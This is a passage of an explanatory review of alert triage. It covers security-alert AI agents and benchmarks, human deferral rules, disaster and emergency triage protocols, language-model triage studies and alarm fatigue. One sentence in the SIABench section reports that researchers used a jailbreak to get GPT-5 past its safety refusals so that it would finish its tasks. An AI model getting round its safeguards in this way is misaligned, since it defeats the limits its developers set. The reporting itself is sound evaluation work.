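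The mix of alerts in the test also limits what we can conclude from the 3.1%. One detection rule, which fires when a web server answers a request with a "400" error, produced 187 of the 225 attack alerts. A related rule for repeated errors from the same source produced another 33. Neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed the rest would have caught 220 attacks with no false alarms, which is more attacks than AIDA caught and fewer false alarms.

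To write that filter, a designer would have needed to know the correct answers already, and the same rules may fire on harmless errors in another network. An agent could still have learned the pattern itself by recording how earlier alerts from each rule turned out, but these agents started each alert afresh.

AIDA's instructions also suit this kind of attack. They include a note to the Strategist that for scans, the contents of the alert may be the only sign of danger, and the team had adjusted them using 170 other alerts from the same four days. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from web scans but only one of the other five, which came from a different kind of scan and from an attacker gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to measure a rate, but gaining administrator rights is more dangerous than scanning a website, and both count equally in the score.

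The team also tested AIDA on a second recorded attack, which used different methods and produced fewer attack alerts. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and escalated two of the 317 harmless ones. It missed the other attack alert because the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge worked from the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the dismissal. A reviewer who sees only what the investigator collected can't easily notice what it didn't look for.

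Even a rate of 12 false alarms per 1,022 harmless alerts could become a burden where attacks are rarer. If one alert in a thousand came from an attack and AIDA kept the same error rates, only about one in thirteen of the alerts it escalated would come from an attack.

Dismissing alerts carefully also takes time. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and about 90% of its searches went into alerts it dismissed. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. At that speed, 10,000 alerts a day would take 35 hours to process, so a single copy would fall further behind every day. Running several copies would solve this for a computer network, but not for an agent whose checks need a nurse or a robot.

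AIDA's results also depended on the language model. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, missing four of 54 attacks and raising one false alarm. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, caught only five of the 54.

### Tests that supply the evidence

Agents seem to do much better when someone else has already found the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SIABench, in which each alert comes with a file of the relevant network traffic. The agent can run analysis tools on the file but doesn't have to decide which part of the network to look at. GPT-5 judged 98% of 100 alerts correctly, and 97.1% of a second set of 35.

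Only five of the 35 alerts in the second set were real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them. An agent that dismissed every alert would have scored 85.7%, the same as the model DeepSeek-Reasoner. The researchers had also separated the attack traffic from the harmless traffic before generating the alerts, so an agent could often find the answer by checking whether the file contained any attack. This check would be less reliable in a live network, where a false alarm can go off during a real attack.

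SIABench scores may be so much higher than ALERT-BENCH scores because the agent is given the evidence, but GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4.1. Even strong models struggled with SIABench's longer investigations, which ask several questions about one incident. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, answered an average of 82% of each incident's questions correctly but got every question right in only 8 of 25 incidents. Failing one question often led to failing later ones. For example, an agent that couldn't extract a malicious document from the traffic couldn't answer any later question about it.

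GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors during Jajodia and colleagues' tests, so they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, to make it finish. A deployed agent might run into the same refusals during an attack.

One way to improve the search is to train the agent to ask better questions. In Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026), *I²C-GRPO*, a group of large models first lists the findings that would matter at each point in an investigation and ranks them. A small model then earns a reward for asking questions aimed at the findings near the top. With K findings on the list, the one in position k has the weight

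(K + 1 − k)²

and the reward is the weight of the findings that the question targets, divided by the total weight. With five findings, the weights are 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. A question aimed at the first finding alone earns 25 ÷ 55, or 45% of the maximum, while one aimed at the last three together earns 25%.

The researchers trained the model on one recorded denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic, and tested it on another. The model wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless cases, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini. False alarms did not fall when the reward was spread more evenly across questions, so concentrating it on the most important ones seems to have mattered. The training scores each question separately without running the search, so it never directly teaches the agent when to stop.

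### Responding to a staged attack

Dismissing an alert in ALERT-BENCH doesn't change what happens next, because the test replays a recording. Nyberg and colleagues instead staged attacks on a working network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker tried to take over machines for two hours while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. The defender could cut a machine off from other parts of the network or switch it off. Either action disrupted the employees' work, even if the alarm was false.

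The researchers gave each machine three scores from 1 to 5, for how much it mattered to keep its data secret, keep its data intact and keep it running. In each time step, the defender lost points equal to the sum of the first two scores for each captured machine, and the third score for each machine it had switched off. The penalty for cutting a machine off was half the penalty for switching it off.

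They compared five kinds of defender. One did nothing, and one acted on every alert. Two had learned by trial and error in a simulator, one with perfectly accurate alerts and one with an error rate of 1%. The fifth kind was people experienced in reading logs. The table gives average costs with the simulated employees at work. The wandering attacker explored widely, and the direct attacker took the fastest path to a payroll server.

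| Defender | Damage, wandering attacker | Disruption, wandering attacker | Total, wandering attacker | Total, direct attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Acts on every alert | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained with accurate alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Trained with 1% errors | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,956 |

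Both the simple rule and the agent trained on accurate alerts stopped most of the damage, but they shut down so much of the network that doing nothing would have caused less harm overall. Training with some false alarms made the agent wait more often, in 94% of its decisions compared with 85% for the agent trained without them.

The real network was noisier than the simulator. With employees at work, each type of warning sign appeared falsely in about 3.3% of the 30-second steps, or roughly eight times in two hours. An agent trained at that rate might have done better still. A designer can measure the false-alarm rate before training by running the network for a while without an attacker, as these researchers did.

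People did far better than the agents against the wandering attacker, although only two people faced it and three faced the other attacker. The people could read the detailed logs in a dashboard, while the agents received only a simplified list of suspected attack steps. The agents also had no action for investigating further, so with every doubtful alert they had to choose between disruption and waiting. People may therefore have done better partly because they could check the alerts.

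Against the direct attacker, no defender did better than the one that did nothing. This result depends on how heavily damage counts. It would have to count about 3.4 times as heavily for the better trained agent to do better than doing nothing, but only about 10% more heavily for the people to do so.

### Language models as defenders

Agents that learn by trial and error often need retraining for every network, but language models may not. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested this in simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. Every five steps, a planner agent chose which part of the network to defend. At each step, an executor agent could isolate a machine there, set up a decoy or do nothing. The attacker followed a script, and the defender saw only noisy alerts.

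In the largest network, the attacker captured a new machine in 17.95% of steps when the defenders choosing the area and the action were both trained agents, even though the researchers had trained them for that network. The rate was 11.75% when the language model Llama 3.3 70B chose the area and a trained agent chose the action, and 1.00% when Llama made both choices without any special training.

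Choosing the right place to look was therefore not enough. In the largest network, three different language models produced identical results when used as planners, which suggests that the executor was limiting them all. Even a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in cybersecurity let the attacker capture a machine in 14.45% of steps when it did both the planning and the execution.

These scores don't show whether the language models overreacted. Simulated defenders lose points for isolating a healthy machine, but the published results cover only the attacker's successes and failures. A model that isolated machines at the slightest suspicion could have scored well here and still been disastrous on the staged network. The results also come from a single random seed, with 20 runs of 100 steps for each setting.

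### Choosing which server to repair first

After an attack has spread, the defender has to decide which machine to recover first. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) combines a language model with a planner to make this decision. It treats recovery as a POMDP, in which the defender has only a belief about which servers the attacker controls. The system can test a repair on a digital twin, a copy of the network, before applying it.

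The planner draws possible situations from the belief and simulates how the attack might spread under different repair orders. It then picks the order with the lowest average cost. While one server is under repair, the penalty for keeping the others waiting is

λ × (sum of importance × position in the queue) × repair time

where λ sets how much delay matters. Suppose three servers have importance 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a repair takes ten minutes. Starting with the most important and leaving the least important until last gives a penalty of (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) × 10 = 12λ during the first repair. The reverse order gives (0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3) × 10 = 21λ.

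This resembles the expected-harm calculation for the hospital alarms, except that each server's repair time isn't known in advance, so the planner uses the average time of earlier repairs for all of them. It therefore can't move a quick repair forward, as the cµ rule would. It also treats the servers' states as independent when it computes its belief about them, although an attack that spreads from one server to another links them.

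Once the planner has chosen a server, a language model with 14 billion parameters proposes commands, and the digital twin tests them. In three staged attacks on a five-server network, the system fully recovered the network in about 90% of runs. Four much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each did so in less than 75% of runs, and their commands took longer to run. Gao and colleagues gave these models the planner's repair order, so this comparison measures how well each system wrote commands. The smaller model also had the advantage of testing its commands on the same digital twin that the researchers later used to score it.

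In a second comparison, the competing systems did have to choose their own order. The combined system's recovery time was 54% to 58% shorter than those of two earlier language-model systems. Those systems also differed in other ways, such as not testing commands on the twin, so the better order may explain only part of the gain.

The recovery times leave out the time spent planning, running the language model and testing commands, which could be a serious omission. A related system in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026), which also simulates the results of possible actions, took an average of 20 minutes to plan five actions. An attacker can keep working during that time, so a plan that saves ten minutes of repairs may not be worth the wait.

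### When to hand a case to a person

ALERT-BENCH counts an attack as caught as soon as the agent escalates it, but the analyst can still fail to recognise it. If analysts recognised 90% of the attacks that AIDA passed to them, they and AIDA together would catch about 87% of attacks instead of 97%.

In machine learning, "learning to defer" means training a system to choose between deciding a case itself and handing it to a person. The training cases record both the right answer and the person's decision, so the system can learn where people do better than it does. This is more useful than handing over every uncertain case, because some of those cases are just as hard for people.

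Suppose that missing a real danger costs 100 units and responding to a false alarm costs 20. An analyst's time on one case is worth 2 units. The analyst overlooks 10% of real dangers and responds needlessly to 5% of false alarms. For an alert with probability p of being real, the expected costs are:

- dismiss: 100p
- respond without asking: 20 × (1 − p)
- hand over: 2 + 10p + (1 − p) = 3 + 9p

Handing the alert to the analyst is the best choice if p is between about 3% and 59%. The agent should dismiss the alert if p is lower and respond by itself if p is higher. If the analyst is so busy that time on the case is worth 10 units, the range shrinks to between 12% and 31%. An agent that always used the first range would send an overloaded analyst many cases that it should have settled itself.

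The rule works well only if the agent estimates p accurately. In the case of the seven email logins, AIDA's Strategist classified a harmless alert as an attack with 95% confidence. An agent applying the rule with that estimate would have responded without asking anyone.

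## Clinical triage protocols measured on patients

The deferral rule needs a probability for every alarm. Rescue crews and triage nurses rarely have one, so they use protocols, short series of questions that assign a colour or level. Researchers have compared these with what later happened to real patients.

### START

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) dates from the 1980s and comes from Orange County, California. Sorting one casualty takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*. The responder asks five questions in order and stops as soon as one of them gives a colour:

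1. Can the person walk? If so, the tag is green (minor).
2. Is the person breathing? If not, the responder repositions the head to open the airway. Someone who then starts breathing is red (immediate), and someone who doesn't is black (dead).
3. Is the person taking more than 30 breaths a minute? If so, red.
4. Is there no pulse at the wrist, or does colour take more than two seconds to return to the skin after pressure? If so, the responder controls any bleeding and tags the person red.
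5. Can the person follow a simple command? If not, red. If so, yellow (delayed).

Someone who walks when told to can follow a command, has enough blood reaching the brain and probably has a pulse. A responder can therefore answer several of the triage questions for a crowd at once by shouting one instruction.

### SALT

A committee of American emergency specialists reviewed nine existing protocols and concluded that none had enough evidence behind it to become a national standard. Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Mass Casualty Triage*, describe the protocol that the committee built from the best parts of the others. It is called SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport):

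1. **Sort.** The responder tells everyone who can walk to go to a certain place, then tells the rest to wave. People who do neither, or who have an obvious threat to life such as heavy bleeding, get the first examination. People who wave come next, and walkers come last.
2. **Treat.** During each examination, the responder controls major bleeding, opens the airway, releases trapped air that is compressing a lung, or injects an antidote, if the person needs it and the supplies are at hand.
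3. **Check breathing.** Anyone who still isn't breathing is black.
4. **Assess.** The responder checks whether the person follows commands or moves purposefully, has a pulse, breathes without distress and has no uncontrolled major bleeding. If all four answers are yes, the tag is green for minor injuries and yellow for anything worse.
5. **Judge survival.** If any answer is no, the tag is red for someone likely to survive with the resources available, and grey ("expectant") for someone who isn't.

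START gives a green tag to everyone who can walk, without examining them, although some may have serious injuries. SALT examines them, but last. Its wave command separates people who can't walk but are alert from those who can't respond. The committee added people with heavy bleeding to the group examined first, because a person can wave and still bleed to death while waiting.

### The Emergency Severity Index

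Nurses use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) on ordinary days in emergency departments. Two American doctors, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, came up with it in 1998, and 94% of US emergency departments now use it, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). Training slides from TTUHSC, a health sciences university in Texas, and the medical reference site FPnotebook explain its five levels, which the nurse reaches through four questions:

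1. Does the patient need immediate lifesaving treatment? If so, level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk? If so, level 2.
3. How many resources will the patient need? Several means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
4. Does a level 3 patient have dangerous vital signs, such as a very fast pulse? If so, the nurse considers level 2.

Resources include laboratory tests, scans, intravenous fluids, injected drugs and a specialist's opinion. A patient with earache usually needs none of these, while one with a sore throat may need a single test.

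ESI uses the resource count as a rough sign of how ill a stable patient is, so it gives higher priority to stable patients who need more work. The count also resembles an estimate of handling time, and if two stable patients were equally urgent, the cµ rule would instead put the quicker case first. Some departments also use the levels to send simple cases to a separate area, so a patient who needs one test doesn't have to wait behind someone who needs five.

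### Why the protocols look like this

All these protocols use a few questions and coarse categories so that a tired person can apply them from memory. The disaster protocols also mix treatment with sorting. Queueing theory supports this apparent exception to the rule of ranking everyone before starting work, because opening an airway takes seconds and a person who can't breathe will die within minutes. The job therefore has a very high cµ index and delays the other casualties very little.

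The grey category follows from counting only the harm that treatment can prevent. An hour of work that probably won't save a dying person has low value, however severe the injuries. The category depends on resources, so a patient who is grey when one ambulance is present may become red when five more arrive. Lerner and colleagues therefore want responders to reassess grey patients often. They also allow a first responder who can't judge a patient's chances to use red until a more experienced person arrives.

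Reassessment matters for the other colours too, because patients get better or worse while they wait. A triage tag records a patient's condition at one moment. Similarly, if an agent never rechecked the labels it gave its alarms, its priority list would gradually become outdated.

### START in a train crash

Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009), in *Does START triage work?*, evaluated START after a freight train and a commuter train carrying 262 people collided in Orange County on 23 April 2002. Paramedics sorted the passengers with START, and the researchers later reviewed the hospital records of 148 patients. They had decided in advance that patients should have been classed as red if they met criteria for a threat to life within six hours of reaching hospital, such as needing a blood transfusion or help with breathing. Other patients who stayed in hospital for at least 24 hours should have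 been yellow, and everyone else green.

| | Should be red | Should be yellow | Should be green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Tagged yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Tagged green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 120 | 148 |

Paramedics overtriaged 79 of the 148 patients (53%) and undertriaged three (2%). Those three were 11% of the 28 patients who should have been classed as red or yellow, but none of the three needed intensive treatment.

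Kahn and colleagues predicted that each colour would reach 90% on both sensitivity and specificity, but none did. Red had a sensitivity of 100%, but only two patients should have been red, so the 95% confidence interval starts at 16%. Its specificity was 77%. Green had a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 89%.

The yellow tag had a sensitivity of 39% and a specificity of 12%. The specificity is so low partly because the figures for red and yellow exclude everyone tagged green. Across all 148 patients, yellow's specificity was 52%.

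START ranked the patients better than it assigned colours. For a random pair of patients who should have had different colours, there was an 81% chance that the more seriously hurt one had the more urgent tag. Patients tagged red reached hospital after a median of 1.3 hours, about an hour before the others. In the vignette tests, several chatbots also put cases in a sensible order but set the boundaries between levels in the wrong places.

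The paramedics didn't always follow the protocol. Seven patients were recorded as walking at the scene but had yellow or red tags, and paramedics seem to have counted people strapped to backboards as unable to walk. Kahn and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the errors came from START and how many from the people using it. In another study, *Presence of undertriage and overtriage in simple triage and rapid treatment*, ambulance crews overtriaged 5.4% of 224 patients by two categories, and everyone in that 5.4% had been able to walk.

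### The same protocol with the opposite errors

Applying a protocol to written records removes this difficulty, because researchers can follow every step exactly. In *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment*, Bhalla, Frey and colleagues (2015) did this for 100 trauma patients at an Ohio hospital. They defined the correct colour by each patient's treatment and outcome. Red was correct for patients who had surgery, a transfusion or a similar intervention within 12 hours of arrival, and yellow for those who had one later. Green was correct for patients who needed only minor care, and black for those who died within 48 hours or left hospital with very severe brain damage.

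START undertriaged 33 of the 100 patients and overtriaged 12, while SALT undertriaged 30 and overtriaged 5. Only the 40 patients who should have had a tag above green could be undertriaged, and START undertriaged 82.5% of them. Of the 29 patients who should have been tagged red, START tagged only 4 red and SALT tagged 6.

START had produced mostly overtriage at the train crash. The mix of patients explains part of the difference. Only 28 of the 148 train passengers should have been red or yellow, so START could have undertriaged at most 19% of them. The definition of red probably matters too. A patient who is bleeding slowly inside may walk, breathe normally and follow commands at first, then need surgery eight hours later. Bhalla and colleagues would count a green tag for that patient as a serious error, although no question in START could have revealed the bleeding. Paramedics can also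 choose a higher colour for someone who looks unwell, which a researcher reading a chart can't do.

Neither result can therefore serve as START's general error rate. One pooled analysis cited by Bazyar and colleagues puts START's accuracy at 73%, with 14% of patients overtriaged and 10% undertriaged, but accuracy in the underlying studies ranged from 27% to 99%. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 studies of START and found that most used simulated disasters and that the studies defined correct triage differently.

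The choice of standard can even change which protocol looks better. Tiyawat and colleagues, whose results for SALT's "delayed" category ranged from 1.3% to 72.2% depending on the standard, also tested META, a Spanish protocol that identifies patients who need urgent surgical examination. The table gives the results for the "immediate" category among the same 3,097 trauma patients.

| Standard for the right answer | META sensitivity | SALT sensitivity | META specificity | SALT specificity |
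|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from breathing, blood pressure and consciousness | 91.5% | 94.9% | 60.8% | 72.7% |
| Expert criteria based on findings and diagnoses | 77.1% | 68.6% | 61.1% | 71.8% |

Whether SALT or META is the more sensitive protocol depends on which of the two standards is used. Both do better against the score, presumably because it uses much the same signs as they do. A designer who tests an alarm policy against a danger score built from the sensors the policy uses would also get inflated results.

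Deaths provide a check that doesn't depend on either standard. Of the patients SALT classed as immediate, 14.3% died, compared with 1.1% of those it classed as delayed. META's figures were 10.5% and 1.6%. Both protocols therefore separate high-risk from low-risk groups, even though they misclassify many individual patients.

### Errors on ordinary days

Emergency department nurses have more time and equipment than a rescue crew, but they also make many triage mistakes. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 US hospitals in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, and estimated that about a third had the wrong ESI level. Nurses using ESI recognised 66% of the critically ill patients. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses chose the correct level only 59% of the time, and blames poor training in applying the index.

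ESI can also look extremely cautious. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, researchers followed 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness and judged ESI by whether each patient went to a critical care unit. By that standard, ESI undertriaged 1.3% of all the patients and overtriaged 65.5%. It missed few critical cases because it treated almost everybody as urgent, including nearly all of the roughly 70% of patients who didn't go to critical care.

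Direct comparisons between disaster and hospital protocols have the same weakness. *Comparison of START triage categories to emergency department triage* (2015) reports that ESI levels 1 to 3 included 95% of the 21 patients who needed an emergency intervention, while START's red and yellow tags included 33%. Levels 1 to 3 cover everyone likely to need several resources, so they can include the serious cases more easily. *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale* reports that, among 105 earthquake victims, START predicted who would go home from the emergency department about as well as a five-level hospital scale.

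### Seven language models on 39,375 visits

Because protocols are written rules, a language model can try to apply them to a nurse's notes. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025. Each model received the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and had to assign an ESI level, choose a clinic and predict whether the patient would be admitted. The study counted an ESI level as correct if it matched the one an emergency physician had assigned at the time.

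The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), which counts an error of two levels four times as much as an error of one. The last column shows the share of all visits they excluded because the model's answer was invalid, for example because it named a nonexistent clinic.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as physician | Average shift towards urgency, in levels | Invalid answers |
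|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 | 3.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4's kappa is about the same as DeepSeek's in the abstract, but 0.402 in the detailed results. Even the best agreement was moderate. DeepSeek's score excludes nearly 3,800 visits for which the model gave no valid answer, and a working agent would have needed a fallback for those patients.

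All seven models chose more urgent levels than the physicians on average, but they made different errors in predicting admission. Qwen predicted admission for about 79% of the patients whom physicians admitted, but also for about 43% of those they sent home. GPT-5 Instant overstated urgency slightly, yet it predicted admission for fewer than 25% of the admitted patients and about 15% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most balanced, at about 75% and 24%. A hospital therefore can't correct all the models with the same adjustment.

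The models were better at recognising the kind of problem than its severity. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and predictive value, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 for sending patients to the eye clinic but 0.19 for sending them to the shock room, which takes the most unstable patients. Some records lacked vital signs, which may have contributed to the difference. An alarm-handling agent with the same weakness would be better at choosing which team to call than at judging how quickly to call them.

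### Agreement with staff and outcomes for patients

Nedos and colleagues didn't follow the patients' outcomes, so a disagreement could be the model's mistake or the physician's. If human triage is wrong as often as Sax and colleagues estimate, a model with a perfect kappa would reproduce many errors.

Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, measured both agreement and outcomes at a Hong Kong hospital. They tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 visits, using either the triage note alone or the note plus local guidelines and similar cases looked up from a database of 3,000 other visits. Senior nurses read the same notes and agreed on the right triage level for each patient. The model's weighted kappa with this consensus was 0.80 using the note alone and 0.90 with look-up.

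The plain model scored 0.80, far above the 0.467 that a later DeepSeek version scored in Greece. Much of the gap may come from how the researchers set the right answer. The Hong Kong nurses judged only the notes, while the Greek physicians had seen the patients and may have reacted to things nobody wrote down.

Wong and Wong then checked the outcomes of 226 of the patients. They classed 130 as serious because the patient had a life-threatening illness, needed substantial treatment or stayed in hospital, and the other 96 as not serious. They counted patients as flagged if triage put them in the top three of five levels.

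| Who did the triage | Serious cases flagged, of 130 | Other cases flagged, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses on duty | 117 (90.0%) | 18 |
| Plain model | 122 (93.8%) | 30 |
| Model with look-up | 124 (95.4%) | 19 |

Wong and Wong combined the two kinds of error into one penalty score, where lower is better. They gave 2 points for each serious case left unflagged and 1 point for each needless flag. A missed life-threatening case would have added 5 points, but there were none. The nurses scored 44, the plain model 46 and the model with look-up 31. With 3 points for each missed serious case, the plain model would have done better than the nurses, scoring 54 to their 57. The model with look-up is best with either weight, though its lead over the nurses on this score was not statistically significant.

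These outcomes are also an imperfect standard, because the triage level a nurse assigned may have influenced how much treatment the patient received. That would make the nurses' decisions look more accurate than they were.

Current models may well do better than the 2025 models tested in Thessaloniki. But Cai and colleagues tested newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, on written cases, and *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) used artificial conversations. Neither kind of test can replace a comparison with real patients' outcomes.

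### What a protocol gives an agent

A protocol is fast and predictable. START has only seven paths from the first question to a colour, so a designer can check all of them before using it. A protocol is also easy to audit, because each tag should follow from a particular answer. Kahn and colleagues could identify seven wrong tags just by finding the word "walking" in the records. The language model with look-up took about a minute per case, and checking its decisions means reading its reasoning.

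Triage is less predictable when a question calls for judgement. In *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance* (Kman, Way and colleagues, 2025), 282 responders and medical trainees triaged virtual patients after a simulated subway bombing. They tagged 75.8% of the patients correctly, but only 50% of the "delayed" ones, and they disagreed about who counted as "expectant".

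Clearer definitions help with some of these judgements. Mehralian, Pazokian and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of SALT Triage method*, asked two nurses to sort 100 simulated patients based on real records, and each nurse undertriaged 33. The researchers then added short definitions of "minor" and "expectant" injuries to the protocol. When the nurses sorted the patients again later, each undertriaged 8 and worked four or five seconds faster per patient. The researchers took the definitions from the standard they used to mark the answers, which probably exaggerates the gain. The remaining errors were the most serious, since both nurses still gave a yellow tag to 8 of the 13 patients who should have had a red one.

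Protocols mostly don't account for how many cases are waiting or what resources are left. START gives a patient the same colour whether 4 ambulances are available or 16, and it doesn't rank patients within a colour. After the train crash, 22 patients had red tags, but only the two critical patients should have. With correct tags, two ambulances would have been enough to take both on the first trip. If each ambulance had instead taken one patient chosen at random from the 22, four ambulances would have had a 3% chance of taking both critical patients on that trip, and sixteen would have had a 52% chance.

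Adjusting the labels for crowding is a poor remedy. The Emergency Nurses Association found that nurses in crowded departments had been choosing ESI levels according to the number of free beds, and in 2023 it removed two questions from the index to discourage this. Relabelling a level 2 patient as level 3 because no bed is free hides the danger from everyone who reads the label later. An agent can avoid this problem by using a protocol only to label each alarm, then working out the order in a separate step, using the labels, handling times and remaining resources. It can update the order whenever any of these change.

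## Alarm fatigue in hospitals and security teams

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many false or useless ones. Prioritising alarms achieves little if the people who receive them have stopped responding. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe a patient who died in 2010 at a prestigious American hospital. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms beforehand, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

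Researchers have proposed several causes of alarm fatigue besides tiredness. People may learn that most alarms are false and choose to ignore some of them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. They may also have too much else to do, or become so used to an alarm that they no longer notice it, which is called habituation. The best remedy depends on the cause. More accurate alarms should reduce the cry-wolf effect, extra staff should reduce overload, and a new sound or design should reduce habituation.

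### Why people stop responding

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

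Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are real, is a poor policy if the alarms all look alike. In that case, either responding to every alarm or ignoring every alarm will always be at least as good. If a quarter of the alarms are real, someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random quarter is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). If a needless response does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 10, the average harm per alarm is 0.75 units for responding to everything, 2.1 for matching and 2.5 for ignoring everything.

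Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, separated the cry-wolf effect from overload. They ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant, where 10% to 90% of the alarms were true. In the first experiment, participants could not check an alarm before deciding. Of the 35 people for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored at least 90% of their alarms.

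In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm, which took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, and participants checked most alarms even when only 10% were true. Increasing the time for a check to about 14 seconds in the third experiment had little effect. In the fourth, participants had an additional task, and they ignored most alarms when only 10% were true but still usually checked when 30% were.

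False alarms therefore gave people a reason to ignore the system, but most ignored it only when they had no means or no time to find out more. Checking also reduced how much other work people did. Participants with mostly unreliable alarms completed about 19% less of it in the second experiment than in the first.

Overload can also stop people from noticing an alarm. In *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* (Giraudet, St-Louis et al., 2015), 15 students had to report a particular tone while deciding whether a simulated aircraft could land. All of them had caught at least 95% of these tones when they had nothing else to do, but they missed more than 31% during difficult landings. All of these tones called for a response, so distrust can't explain the misses.

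Electrodes on the students' heads showed that the brain's early response to the tones was the same under heavy load, but a later response linked to attention was much weaker. The students' brains seem to have registered the tones without the students noticing them. It is still disputed how general this effect is. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an earlier experiment in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy visual task but only seven did during a hard one. It also describes four later experiments with sounds that found no such effect.

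The evidence for habituation is weaker. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians in the New York area responded to about 1.3 million on-screen reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

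Ancker and colleagues found no month-by-month decline in the effectiveness of six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study, although habituation should have caused one. They also cite a study in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The effect of repeated reminders may partly be the cry-wolf effect, because a reminder that a doctor has already dismissed for the same patient is rarely useful the next time.

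### How many hospital alarms matter

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2.56 million alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms with the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat produced too weak a signal in six of the monitor's seven views of the heart, accounted for 45% of the 12,671 alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too, so this patient doesn't explain the high rate.

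The share of alarms that are real also varies widely by type. About 68% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, were real, compared with 33% of those for a stopped heart and 3% of those for a slow rhythm called ventricular bradycardia. An agent that gave every rhythm alarm the average 11% chance of being real would badly underestimate the ventricular fibrillation alarms. An agent needs a separate estimate for each type, and preferably for each patient.

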